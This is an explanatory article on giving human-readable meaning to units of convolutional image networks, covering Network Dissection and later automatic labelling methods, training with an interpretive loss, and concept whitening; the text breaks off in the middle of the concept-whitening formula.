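# Semantic concepts and logical knowledge in the interpretation of convolutional networks

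## What convolutional networks leave unexplained, and four ways to add meaning

A convolutional neural network assigns a label, such as "cat", to an image by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer. Programmers choose the number and size of the layers, but nobody specifies what the network should look for. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the network's labels agree with those that people gave to a large set of example images. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). Transformers, a design that came from language processing, have since become dominant.

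A convolutional network can classify nearly every cat image correctly even if its builders cannot explain what any of its internal values represent. Some researchers address this by linking parts of the network to human concepts. Others use logic, either to describe what the parts respond to or to constrain what the network learns.

### From an image to activation maps

To a computer, a small colour photograph is a block of numbers: 32 rows, 32 columns, and three values at each pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. In Li and colleagues' worked example, a filter is a block of 5 by 5 by 3 weights, so it covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. The computer lays the filter over the patch in one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 values by the weight that falls on it, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. That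 gives a single number. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again:

$$a[x,y] = b + \sum_{i,j,c} \mathrm{image}[x+i,\; y+j,\; c]\cdot w[i,j,c]$$

A filter 5 pixels wide fits at 28 positions in a row of 32 (32 − 5 + 1), so the whole sweep produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers. Each number is an activation, and the grid is the filter's activation map, so six filters produce six maps.

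The textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a one-dimensional example in which the filter (−1, 1) slides along the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 5 and produces 1, 1, 1, 4, −2. Each result is the difference between two neighbouring values, so the 4 marks the jump from 3 to 7. In an image, a jump in brightness is an edge. People used to design filters like this one by hand, but training now finds most of them. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that detects a cat's ear in the top left corner also detects it in the bottom right.

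After the sweep, a function called ReLU usually replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer treats the six maps as an image with six colours. Ten filters of 5 by 5 by 6 weights turn them into ten maps of 24 by 24, and each number in those maps depends on a patch of 9 by 9 pixels in the photograph. Pooling layers shrink a map, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 square, which makes that patch grow faster from layer to layer. Networks that classify whole images typically end in fully connected layers, where each neuron uses every number from the layer before and gives one number for the entire image.

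A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer (one filter's output across all positions) or one neuron of another kind of layer. Terms vary in the literature, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), uses "neuron", "unit" and "filter" for the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept.

Suppose a unit deep in the network has an activation of 3.7 at one spot in a photograph. We know exactly how the number was computed, as a weighted sum of other activations that are themselves weighted sums, but we can't tell from this what it means. It isn't a probability or a measurement on any outside scale, and its size is partly arbitrary. In a network that uses only ReLU between its layers, doubling the filter's weights and bias and halving the weights that the next layer applies to its map would change the 3.7 to 7.4 without changing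 the network's output for any image. To give the number meaning, someone has to look at many images and find, for instance, that the unit's activation rarely gets that high and that there is a tail at the spot whenever it does.

*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) uses the term "semantic gap" for the missing correspondence between an image's low-level features, such as pixels, and a description in human terms, such as "this is a cat, and that is its tail". The same gap exists at every unit inside a convolutional network.

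A concept, meaning a property or kind that people can name, such as striped, tail or cat, would fill this gap. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more exactly as a pair made up of a set of descriptions and a set of objects, each of which determines the other. For example, the objects might be a tabby cat, a zebra and a Dalmatian, and the descriptions "striped" and "cat". "Striped" together with {tabby, zebra} is a concept, because only those two animals are striped and "striped" is the only description they share. "Striped" together with the zebra alone is not a concept, because the tabby is striped too. On this definition, labelling a unit "striped" makes a claim, which can be false, about which things the unit picks out.

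### Enough logic for cats and tails

First-order logic, or predicate logic, is a notation for claims about objects. A predicate stands for a property. If $b$ names a region in a photograph, $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$ is the claim that the region shows a cat. A relation is a predicate that takes two or more names. For example, $\mathrm{partOf}(t,b)$ is the claim that $t$ is part of $b$. *Predicate Logic* (Keller, 2011) lists the usual symbols for combining these into larger claims.

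| Symbol | Reading | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg$ | not | $\neg\mathrm{Cat}(t)$ | $t$ is not a cat |
| $\land$ | and | $\mathrm{Tail}(t) \land \mathrm{partOf}(t,b)$ | $t$ is a tail and is part of $b$ |
| $\lor$ | or (or both) | $\mathrm{Cat}(b) \lor \mathrm{Tail}(b)$ | $b$ is a cat or a tail |
| $\to$ | if, then | $\mathrm{Cat}(b) \to \neg\mathrm{Tail}(b)$ | if $b$ is a cat, it is not a tail |
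| $\forall x$ | for all | $\forall x(\mathrm{Tail}(x) \to \neg\mathrm{Cat}(x))$ | no tail is a cat |
| $\exists x$ | there is | $\exists x(\mathrm{Tail}(x) \land \mathrm{partOf}(x,b))$ | $b$ has a tail |

"For all" and "there is" do work that the other symbols cannot do. Without them, as a logic text from UT Austin points out, the only way to make a claim about many objects is to join up one statement for each. With them, "every cat has a tail" takes one line:

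$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Cat}(x) \to \exists y\,(\mathrm{Tail}(y) \land \mathrm{partOf}(y,x)))$$

In classical logic, an if-then claim is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A single tailless cat, such as a Manx, is therefore enough to refute the rule "if something is a cat, then it has a tail." A tailless dog doesn't refute it, and the rule is true for an album with no cats.

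The order of the names in a relation matters and is easy to get wrong. Donadello and colleagues define $\mathrm{partOf}(x,y)$ as "$x$ is a part of $y$", but their printed rule about cats reverses the two names, so read strictly it means that every cat is a part of some tail.

### Three things people call interpretability

People ask for an interpretable model when a good test score isn't enough to answer their questions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model for triage, they would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the risk down.

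Lipton complains that "interpretability" covers several different ideas and that researchers claim it without saying which they mean. For image networks, it helps to distinguish three of them: a person can name what a part of the network responds to, predict what the network will do, or correct the network.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses interpretability in the sense of naming, defining it as the alignment of units with a set of human concepts. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, where every part of a model has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns against trusting decomposability blindly. In a model of flu risk, the weight on "vaccinated" looks easy to read, but it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

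In a very strict form of prediction, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can work through every step from input to output in reasonable time. Image networks require far too many steps for this. Li and colleagues count 768,000 multiply-and-add operations for one modest layer of ten filters on a 32 by 32 image. Nor can anyone check a person's predictions on every possible input, since there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels. People therefore have to predict from some summary of the network, and a set of named concepts could serve as one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues for judging interpretations by such predictions on new inputs, which researchers rarely do. More often, they change something inside the network and check whether they predicted the effect.

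Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, include correction in interpretability, which they define as the extent to which users can understand and manipulate the features a network has learned. They want a single method for understanding a model, predicting its behavior and repairing it.

Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. Somebody who knows that a unit responds to tails may still not know whether later layers use that response as evidence for "cat", as evidence against "bird", or not at all. Somebody who has watched a network for a month may predict its outputs well without being able to say what any unit represents. An engineer can often fix an error by adding training images without knowing what caused it. Barbiero and colleagues agree that a user must be able to predict a model's outputs,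 but they also require that the model's variables mean what people mean by the same words, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for a person. They criticise earlier definitions of interpretability for giving no formal way to check whether a model meets them.

Moving from naming to correcting needs particular care. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of two rival readings of a model, one in which it handles gender directly and one in which it uses professions as a proxy. Both readings are reproducible. Their predictions differ only for inputs unlike the training data, so one has to compare them on such inputs before choosing a repair. For a unit named "tail", the equivalent would be to say in advance what the network will do with a tailless cat, or with a tail on its own.

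### Four ways to add meaning

Lee and colleagues describe concepts as a natural link between learning and reasoning. People can extract concepts from a trained network or insert knowledge of concepts into one, and both approaches have advocates.

Bau and colleagues hold that ordinary training sometimes produces units that match human concepts, even when nothing in the training encourages this, so one way to understand a network is to find these units and identify the concepts they match. Their method, Network Dissection, compares every unit with a broad set of labelled visual concepts and names the unit after its best match if the match is good enough.

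Dong and colleagues object that methods applied after training can explain a given model but cannot learn an interpretable one. They introduce the concepts during training through an interpretive loss, a penalty that pushes the hidden features to predict topics drawn from people's descriptions.

Mu and Andreas (2020) argue in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* that a single word may be too simple to describe a neuron, which can respond to a logical combination of concepts or to several unrelated things. They search for the logical formula that best fits the neuron's behaviour, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

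Donadello and colleagues say that background knowledge, such as the fact that tails are parts of cats, can greatly help to bridge the semantic gap. They train logic tensor networks, which learn from numerical data while making a set of logical formulas as true as possible.

This use of logic differs in purpose from the other three approaches. Donadello and colleagues applied logic tensor networks to images to learn better from them. The "interpretation" in their title means listing the objects in a picture and how they relate. They use a convolutional network only to supply the input numbers and don't try to explain its units. If the result is interpretable, that is because its predicates have readable names, one for each type of object (Dog, Cat, Tail, Muzzle) and one for the part-of relation. A person can read the rules and check how true $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$ is for a given region $b$. But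 the person who wrote the formula chose the word "Cat", and the function learned for it in training depends on many numbers and is no easier to understand than a unit.

One of three disputed points is whether logical knowledge improves what a network learns from images and, if it does, whether it still helps when correct labels are plentiful.

Another question is whether the names people give to units, whether single words or formulas, are accurate. A unit named "tail" might respond just as strongly to ropes, or might not respond to most tails.

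A network can satisfy the rules without having learned the concepts in them. Suppose the only rules are that every cat has a tail and every dog has a tail. A network that applied "Cat" to all the dogs and "Dog" to all the cats would satisfy both. A few labelled photographs would reveal the swap, so much of the disagreement is about how much of a predicate's meaning rules can fix by themselves and how much has to come from labels.

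## Naming units after training

Most people who want to understand a network already have a trained, working one, often made by somebody else. Naming its units doesn't change its weights, so its outputs and accuracy stay the same. Bau and colleagues' procedure needs only a forward pass (feeding images in and recording the activations), so it works on any convolutional network. They ran it on networks trained to classify objects, recognise places, colour black-and-white photographs and solve picture puzzles.

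The method also gives each unit a score, which can be compared between units and between networks. Without a score, someone has to look at the images that activate a unit most and decide, for example, that it detects lamps. Two people may disagree, and nobody can do this by hand for every unit of a large network.

Dong and colleagues correctly object that naming units after training cannot make a network more interpretable. But researchers can measure many networks in the same way to find out which training choices lead to more nameable units, and Bau and colleagues did this too.

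### Scoring a unit against a list of concepts

Network Dissection starts from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image datasets. Most of the images have pixel-accurate outlines of the objects, parts and materials in them. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped words of position such as "left" and "top". A pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" therefore counts as "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports 1,197 concepts in the final list. Coverage is uneven, with an average of 491 sample images per object and 38 per scene.

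The program runs every Broden image through the network and collects a unit's activations at all positions in all images. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of unit $k$'s activations exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so the arbitrary scale of its activations doesn't affect which spots count as active. If all of a unit's activations doubled, its threshold would double too.

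An activation map deep in a network is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the size of the concept outlines. It places each activation at the centre of the patch of the photograph it depends on and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values (bilinear interpolation). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.

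Now the program can treat the unit as if somebody had built it to outline a concept, and mark its work. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose that in one photograph a unit's active region has 200 pixels, the tail has 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, however, so errors elsewhere count as well. If the unit is also active on 100 pixels of a rope in a photograph with no tail, the score falls to 100/500 = 0.20. If a third photograph has a tail of 300 pixels and the unit does not respond to it, the score falls again, to 100/800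 = 0.125. (The sums leave out images that have no labels of the same category as $c$, since an image in which nobody marked any parts cannot count against a tail unit.)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. When several concepts pass, the unit takes the name of the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues chose 0.04 for their comparisons and report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

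That standard is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each meet it if they share just 77. Scores are low partly because a unit counts as active at only 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the active region lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.5/5 = 0.1. The best units for buses and aeroplanes in Zhou and colleagues' comparison scored just over 0.25, and many units get their names with far less overlap. The invented tail unit, which scored 0.25 on a single photograph, would be among the best if it did as well on all of them.

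### What the scores showed in networks of the 2010s

Zhou and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, after it had been trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. They asked people to describe each unit from the image patches that activated it most, and had other people check the descriptions. They kept the units whose descriptions passed and sorted them by type.

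| Layer | Describable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In layer 1, 55 of the 57 describable units respond to colours or textures. By layer 5, 151 of 194 respond to parts, objects or scenes. Network Dissection's automatic labels show the same shift.

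To compare whole networks, both papers count how many different concepts have at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so deeper designs mostly did better. But VGG led when Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units in the layer, which suggests that ResNet owed part of its lead to having more units. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. The proposed explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so a network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from detecting stoves and sinks.

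The kinds of detectors a network developed depended heavily on its training task. Networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as putting shuffled image pieces back in place or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour photographs received only grey images as input and had almost no colour detectors. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors. Units seem to come to represent whatever helps with the task, as Bau and colleagues also suggest.

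They then varied the training of AlexNet but kept the task the same. Detectors for objects and parts appeared after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Three runs from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors and kept accuracy within about half a percentage point of the original. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

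Batch normalization, which rescales the activations at each layer during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply cut the number of detectors. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the one whose units are harder to name. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to spread a concept over several units. In a separate test, they mixed a layer's units by a random rotation, which removed 80% of the detected concepts without changing what the network could do.

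Retraining a network can also make its units' names inaccurate, so the units have to be named again. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concepts. Another unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In most of the units that changed, the old and new concepts shared some shape, texture or colour.

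### From a fixed list to free descriptions

All these counts depend on Broden. If a unit responds to something people could name but Broden doesn't list, it gets a poor score or a wrong word. Raters took one AlexNet unit for a window detector, but the program labelled it "chequered". Raters accepted only 37% of the program's labels in layer 1, against 71% in layer 5, because Broden has too few words for simple colours and patterns. Adding a concept means paying people to outline it in many images. Mu and Andreas join the existing words into formulas, which makes more labels possible but adds no words to the list.

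One way out is to have a program write the description. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built such a program, MILAN. Its input is the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked. MILAN looks for the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with this set of regions, $E$:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

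Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for a unit picked at random. Subtracting $\log p(d)$ penalises descriptions that fit everything. One real unit responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people would call its regions "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.06, but would use "animals" for 5% of all units and "grass near animals" for 0.1%. An ordinary captioning program would choose "animals". The scores are $\log(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.7$ and $\log(0.06/0.001) \approx 4.1$, so MILAN would choose the more specific phrase. In practice the full penalty also penalises common words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases, so MILAN multiplies $\log p(d)$ by 0.2. "Grass near animals" still scores higher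 in this example, but narrowly (−1.4 against −1.7).

Both of MILAN's probabilities come from models trained on descriptions written by people. Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 descriptions by showing three people per unit the image regions that activated it, for about 20,000 units from seven networks. On networks left out of the training, MILAN's phrases were closer to the human descriptions than Network Dissection's words were. Some of MILAN's phrases were still badly wrong. For example, it gave the description "noodle dishes" to a unit that people had connected with yellow and green animals, food and instruments.

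MILAN's descriptions were good enough to guide a modest repair of a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a small ResNet on ten kinds of object and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They then tested it on images with a random, usually wrong, name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, against 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. They used some misleading images to decide how many units to delete. When they made that decision without misleading images, the gain was 3.1 points. Deleting units in order of importance, without using the descriptions, gained less than one point.

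MILAN uses a collection of human descriptions instead of a list of concepts. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that relying on such a collection limits MILAN on tasks the collection doesn't cover.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid collecting any labels. They rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors and that learned from captioned images to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect takes the network to be explained, any set of unlabelled images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. For each image $x_i$ and word $t_j$, the inner product of their CLIP vectors measures how well the word fits the image. For each unit, the program records the average of its activation map on every image. Then it looks for the word that fits the images on which the unit is most active:

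$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \log \prod_{x}\bigl[1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

$B_k$ is the set of images that activate unit $k$ strongly, and $p(x \in B_k)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far image $x$ belongs to it. The bracket equals 1 when this value is 0, so the image has no effect, and equals $p(t \mid x)$, CLIP's estimate of the word's probability for that image, when the value is 1. The last term penalises words that fit everything, as in MILAN. Cosine similarity (a simple correlation-like measure) between the unit's activations and CLIP's scores did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images on which the unit is hardly active.

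CLIP-Dissect labels each unit with a single word from a list. To test it without human raters, Oikarinen and Weng used the last layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class and its correct name is known. With Broden's images and words for both methods, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of 267 such units in a ResNet trained on places, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect took four minutes to label all units in five layers of a ResNet-50. But someone still has to supply the list of words, and averaging over the activation map discards where in the image the unit was active.

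Describe-and-Dissect needs no list and no collection of human descriptions. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, start with unlabelled images and add close-up crops of the regions where the unit is most active. A captioning model describes each of the most activating images, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the program feeds all 50 to the network and ranks them by the unit's activation. The score of candidate $j$ is

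$$\mathrm{score}_j = (N - \mathrm{rank}_j)\cdot E_j$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $\mathrm{rank}_j$ is the candidate's place when the program orders all five by how strongly their best pictures activate the unit, and $E_j$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the photographs that activated the unit in the first place. The output is the phrase with the highest score.

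Bai and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 5, the labels that four methods gave to 800 ResNet-50 units. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. People chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of the four in 51% of cases. But the raters saw only the ten images that activated each unit most. If all ten showed cats in cardboard boxes, "cat in a box" would get a high rating even for a unit that responds to the cardboard alone.

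### Adding images that don't activate the unit

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, April 2026) aims to solve this problem by pairing each of a unit's top images with a contrasting one. From the images that activate the unit less than its average, the method selects the one most similar to the top image according to CLIP. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. Whatever the two images share can't explain why one activates the unit more than the other.

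They use the pairs twice. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, receives both sets of images and proposes concepts that appear in the activating images but not in the others. With three proposals for each of 200 units, this gave 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when the model received only the activating images.

The pairs also help to choose among the proposals. If $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ are the CLIP vectors of an activating image and its partner, both of length 1, the method subtracts from the first vector the part that points in the direction of the second:

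$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector has the largest inner product with the sum. To see why the subtraction helps, suppose CLIP vectors have only two components, one for "cat" and one for "carton". The cat in a carton is (0.8, 0.6) and the cat on the sofa is (1, 0). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so the unit gets the wrong name. The vector becomes (0, 0.6) with $\gamma = 1$ and (0.4, 0.6) with $\gamma = 0.5$, so "carton" scores higher in both cases.

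In one example, older methods labeled a unit "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all the images that activated it most contained a spider. The new method labeled it "spider web", and pictures generated from that label activated the unit strongly.

Bouanani and colleagues scored each label by generating pictures from it and dividing the unit's average activation on those pictures by its highest activation on real images. They tested 200 units in each of four models. On ResNet-50, with a fixed list of class names, the new method scored 34.4% and CLIP-Dissect scored 31.1%. On ResNet-101 the scores were 37.1% and 36.2%, a difference well within the margin of error for that model. The advantage over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant when they pooled the results from all four models.

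Improving the proposed labels raised scores more than improving how they were selected. CLIP-Dissect's score on ResNet-50 rose from 31.1% to 36.4% when a vision-language model added labels based on activating images, and to 38.9% when the model was also given contrasting images. With the same proposed labels, the new selection rule added another two or three points. An older method, Linear Explanations, still did best on a different measure, the correlation between a unit's activation on real images and an image-text model's score for how well the label fits those images.

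The subtraction can go too far. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same landscape, so the method subtracted much of what elephants share with other animals and named the unit "elephant tree", which is a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gave "African elephant". The problem was worse with close-up photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets of images were so alike that full subtraction removed most of the useful information. With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, full subtraction scored 12% on the correlation measure, while CLIP-Dissect scored 21%. Half-strength subtraction with better proposals scored 25%, the best result in that test, but nobody yet has a principled way to choose $\gamma$ in advance.

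Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested the choices in such a pipeline one at a time in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, an ICLR workshop paper. Most of the features they labelled came from sparse autoencoders, and none were convolutional channels. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The images were computer-generated faces, slides of tumour tissue and satellite pictures. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature from a sample of images, then used only the label to guess which of up to 200 new images would activate the feature. The guesses were scored with F1, which combines the share of chosen images that did activate the feature with the share of activating images that were chosen. Random guessing gets about 50%.

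Showing more images always helped. Going from one activating image to 24 raised the score from 48% to 61% for faces, from 64% to 68% for tissue and from 63% to 70% for satellite pictures. Showing only the most activating images often worked less well than sampling from a broad range of activations. For tissue and satellite pictures, the most activating images scored 64% and 65%, while the broader samples scored 70% and 71%. One feature that represented pale, weakly stained tissue was most active on empty slides. This is a problem for every method that represents a unit by its top few images, including MILAN, which uses 15.

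Meissen and colleagues' result on contrasting images seems to contradict Bouanani and colleagues'. Random images with low activations improved the labels on all three datasets. Real images chosen for their similarity made the labels worse than showing no contrasting images (62% against 67% for satellite pictures, for instance). Meissen and colleagues conclude that real pairs differing only in the relevant concept are rare. Artificial pairs, in which a generator added or removed the concept, worked best for faces (67%), where it is clear what removing a pair of glasses means. They did worse than random images on the other two datasets, where it can be harder to say what removing a concept means, as with open water in a satellite picture.

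The two papers differ in their images, features, and methods of finding similar images and scoring labels, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Bouanani and colleagues used ImageNet, which has many photographs of similar things in different settings, so a good partner may be easier to find there. Their trouble with skin lesions is consistent with this explanation.

Meissen and colleagues also ran the pipeline on face features whose meaning they knew, because they had trained a simple classifier for each one. With artificial pairs, the generated labels scored 87.5%, compared with 88.2% for the true names. For the autoencoder features of the same faces, the best score was 67%. So the pipeline can recover a name when a feature has one. Part of the gap between 67% and 87.5% may come from autoencoder features that no short phrase describes well.

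## Training units to carry named concepts

If ordinary training leaves a network with no unit for "tail", no naming method will find one. Dong and colleagues add that a network's errors are extremely hard to correct when people interpret it only after training. They designed their interpretive loss to solve both problems.

### Learning topics along with captions

Their system captions short videos. It feeds 28 frames from each video to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, which turns each frame into 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network, which is designed for sequences, processes these numbers forward and backward through the video and produces a feature vector $v_i$ for each frame. A second recurrent network turns the vectors into a sentence. The dataset contains 1,970 YouTube clips, each with about 40 descriptions written by people.

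Dong and colleagues derived the topics from those descriptions with a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. They counted all the descriptions of a clip as one document, and the model produced 100 topics. They then gave each clip a list $s$ of 100 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every topic that occurs in its descriptions. Topics are looser than concepts. "Dog", "tail", "barking" and "wagging" belong to a single topic, so a unit that helps to predict that topic might respond to dogs, to tails or to both. Another topic, about walking, includes "turtle".

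Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\lVert f(\bar v) - s \rVert^2$$

The first is the caption loss, which is low when the system gives a high probability to a human description $y$ of the video $x$. The second is the interpretive loss, which is the squared error when a small two-layer network $f$ predicts the topics from $\bar v$, the average of the feature vectors over all frames. With only three topics, if the right answer is (1, 0, 0) and $f$ gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which worked best on a separate set of clips, so this error would add 0.014 to the total loss.

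The size of $f$ matters because a large $f$ could recover the topics from almost any combination of activations, so no single unit would need to represent a topic. If $f$ simply copied its input, the features would have to become copies of the topics, and the captions might get worse.

A further step, prediction difference maximization, gives the units their names. For a video in which topic $i$ occurs, the program sets each unit to zero in turn and picks the one whose removal lowers the topic's score most:

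$$j^* = \arg\max_j \bigl([f(\bar v)]_i - [f(\bar v_{\setminus j})]_i\bigr)$$

Suppose $f$ gives "dog" a score of 0.9 for some video. The score is 0.3 without unit 12, 0.8 without unit 40 and 0.95 without unit 77. The drops are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.05, so unit 12 gets the name "dog". The program repeats this for all training videos, and a unit that gets the names of several topics keeps only one of them.

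Now suppose that unit 31 also responds to dogs, and that $f$ needs only one of units 12 and 31. The score is 0.9 when either is active and 0.1 when neither is. Setting just one of them to zero doesn't change the score, because the other is still active. Both drops are therefore 0, and the name goes to unit 40, which contributes very little, instead of to either dog detector. This can happen because $f$ has two layers and its output can level off. If $f$ were a plain weighted sum, each drop would equal the unit's own contribution. Removing units in pairs would expose the redundancy, but it takes far more runs.

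The names also describe what a unit contributes to $f$, which only predicts topics. The caption generator takes the same features as input and may use them differently.

### Better captions, thin evidence of understanding

In 2017 Dong and colleagues found that training for interpretability did not reduce accuracy, although many people expected it to. BLEU, which scores how closely a caption's word sequences match those in human captions, was 0.446 with the interpretive loss and 0.416 without it. METEOR, another measure of the match, hardly changed (0.297 against 0.295). The team then reused the features to recognise eleven actions, such as diving and horse riding, in 800 test videos. Accuracy was 91.13% with the interpretive loss and 88.50% without it, a difference of 21 videos. The same network trained from scratch on the action videos reached 90.13%, eight videos fewer than with the interpretive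 loss. The paper gives no figures for repeated runs, so chance may account for some of these differences.

The topics also let users correct a caption. If the system fails to mention polar bears, the user supplies the missing topic. The program looks up the units with that name and raises each by its average activation in training videos that contain the topic. Then it retrains the recurrent network to produce the raised features by itself, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. Dong and colleagues tried this on 20 test videos with poor captions. They made each correction on the first half of a video and got a better caption for the second half in 17 cases. Caption scores on the whole test set didn't fall.

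But the second half of a polar bear video probably shows the same bears in the same snow. A network could pass this test by learning about one video, so passing is weak evidence for the claim that similar errors will never happen again. Dong and colleagues explain that their test set was too small and varied to contain the same mistake twice. They don't compare their method with simply retraining on a corrected caption, so it isn't clear how much the named units helped.

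The evidence that people can understand the features is weaker still. It consists of plots for four topics, in which a few units stand out, and plots of activations over time for some of the videos. There is no figure for all 100 topics and no study with users. GoogLeNet's weights stayed fixed throughout, and all the named units are in the recurrent layer above it, so the method did not make the convolutional units any easier to interpret.

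### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) works on the convolutional layers themselves. Network Dissection had shown that randomly rotating a layer's units can leave most of the nameable ones no longer matching a concept, without changing what the network can do. Concept whitening instead looks for a rotation that aligns each chosen concept with a single channel.

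It starts by whitening the layer. If $z$ is the vector of channel activations, $\mu$ its average and $\Sigma$ the table of covariances between channels, then

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

gives new channels that all have the same variance and no correlation with each other. Rotating them keeps them uncorrelated, so the method can choose any rotation it likes. It chooses axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$, at right angles to each other, that maximise

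$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{\top}\,\psi(z(x))$$

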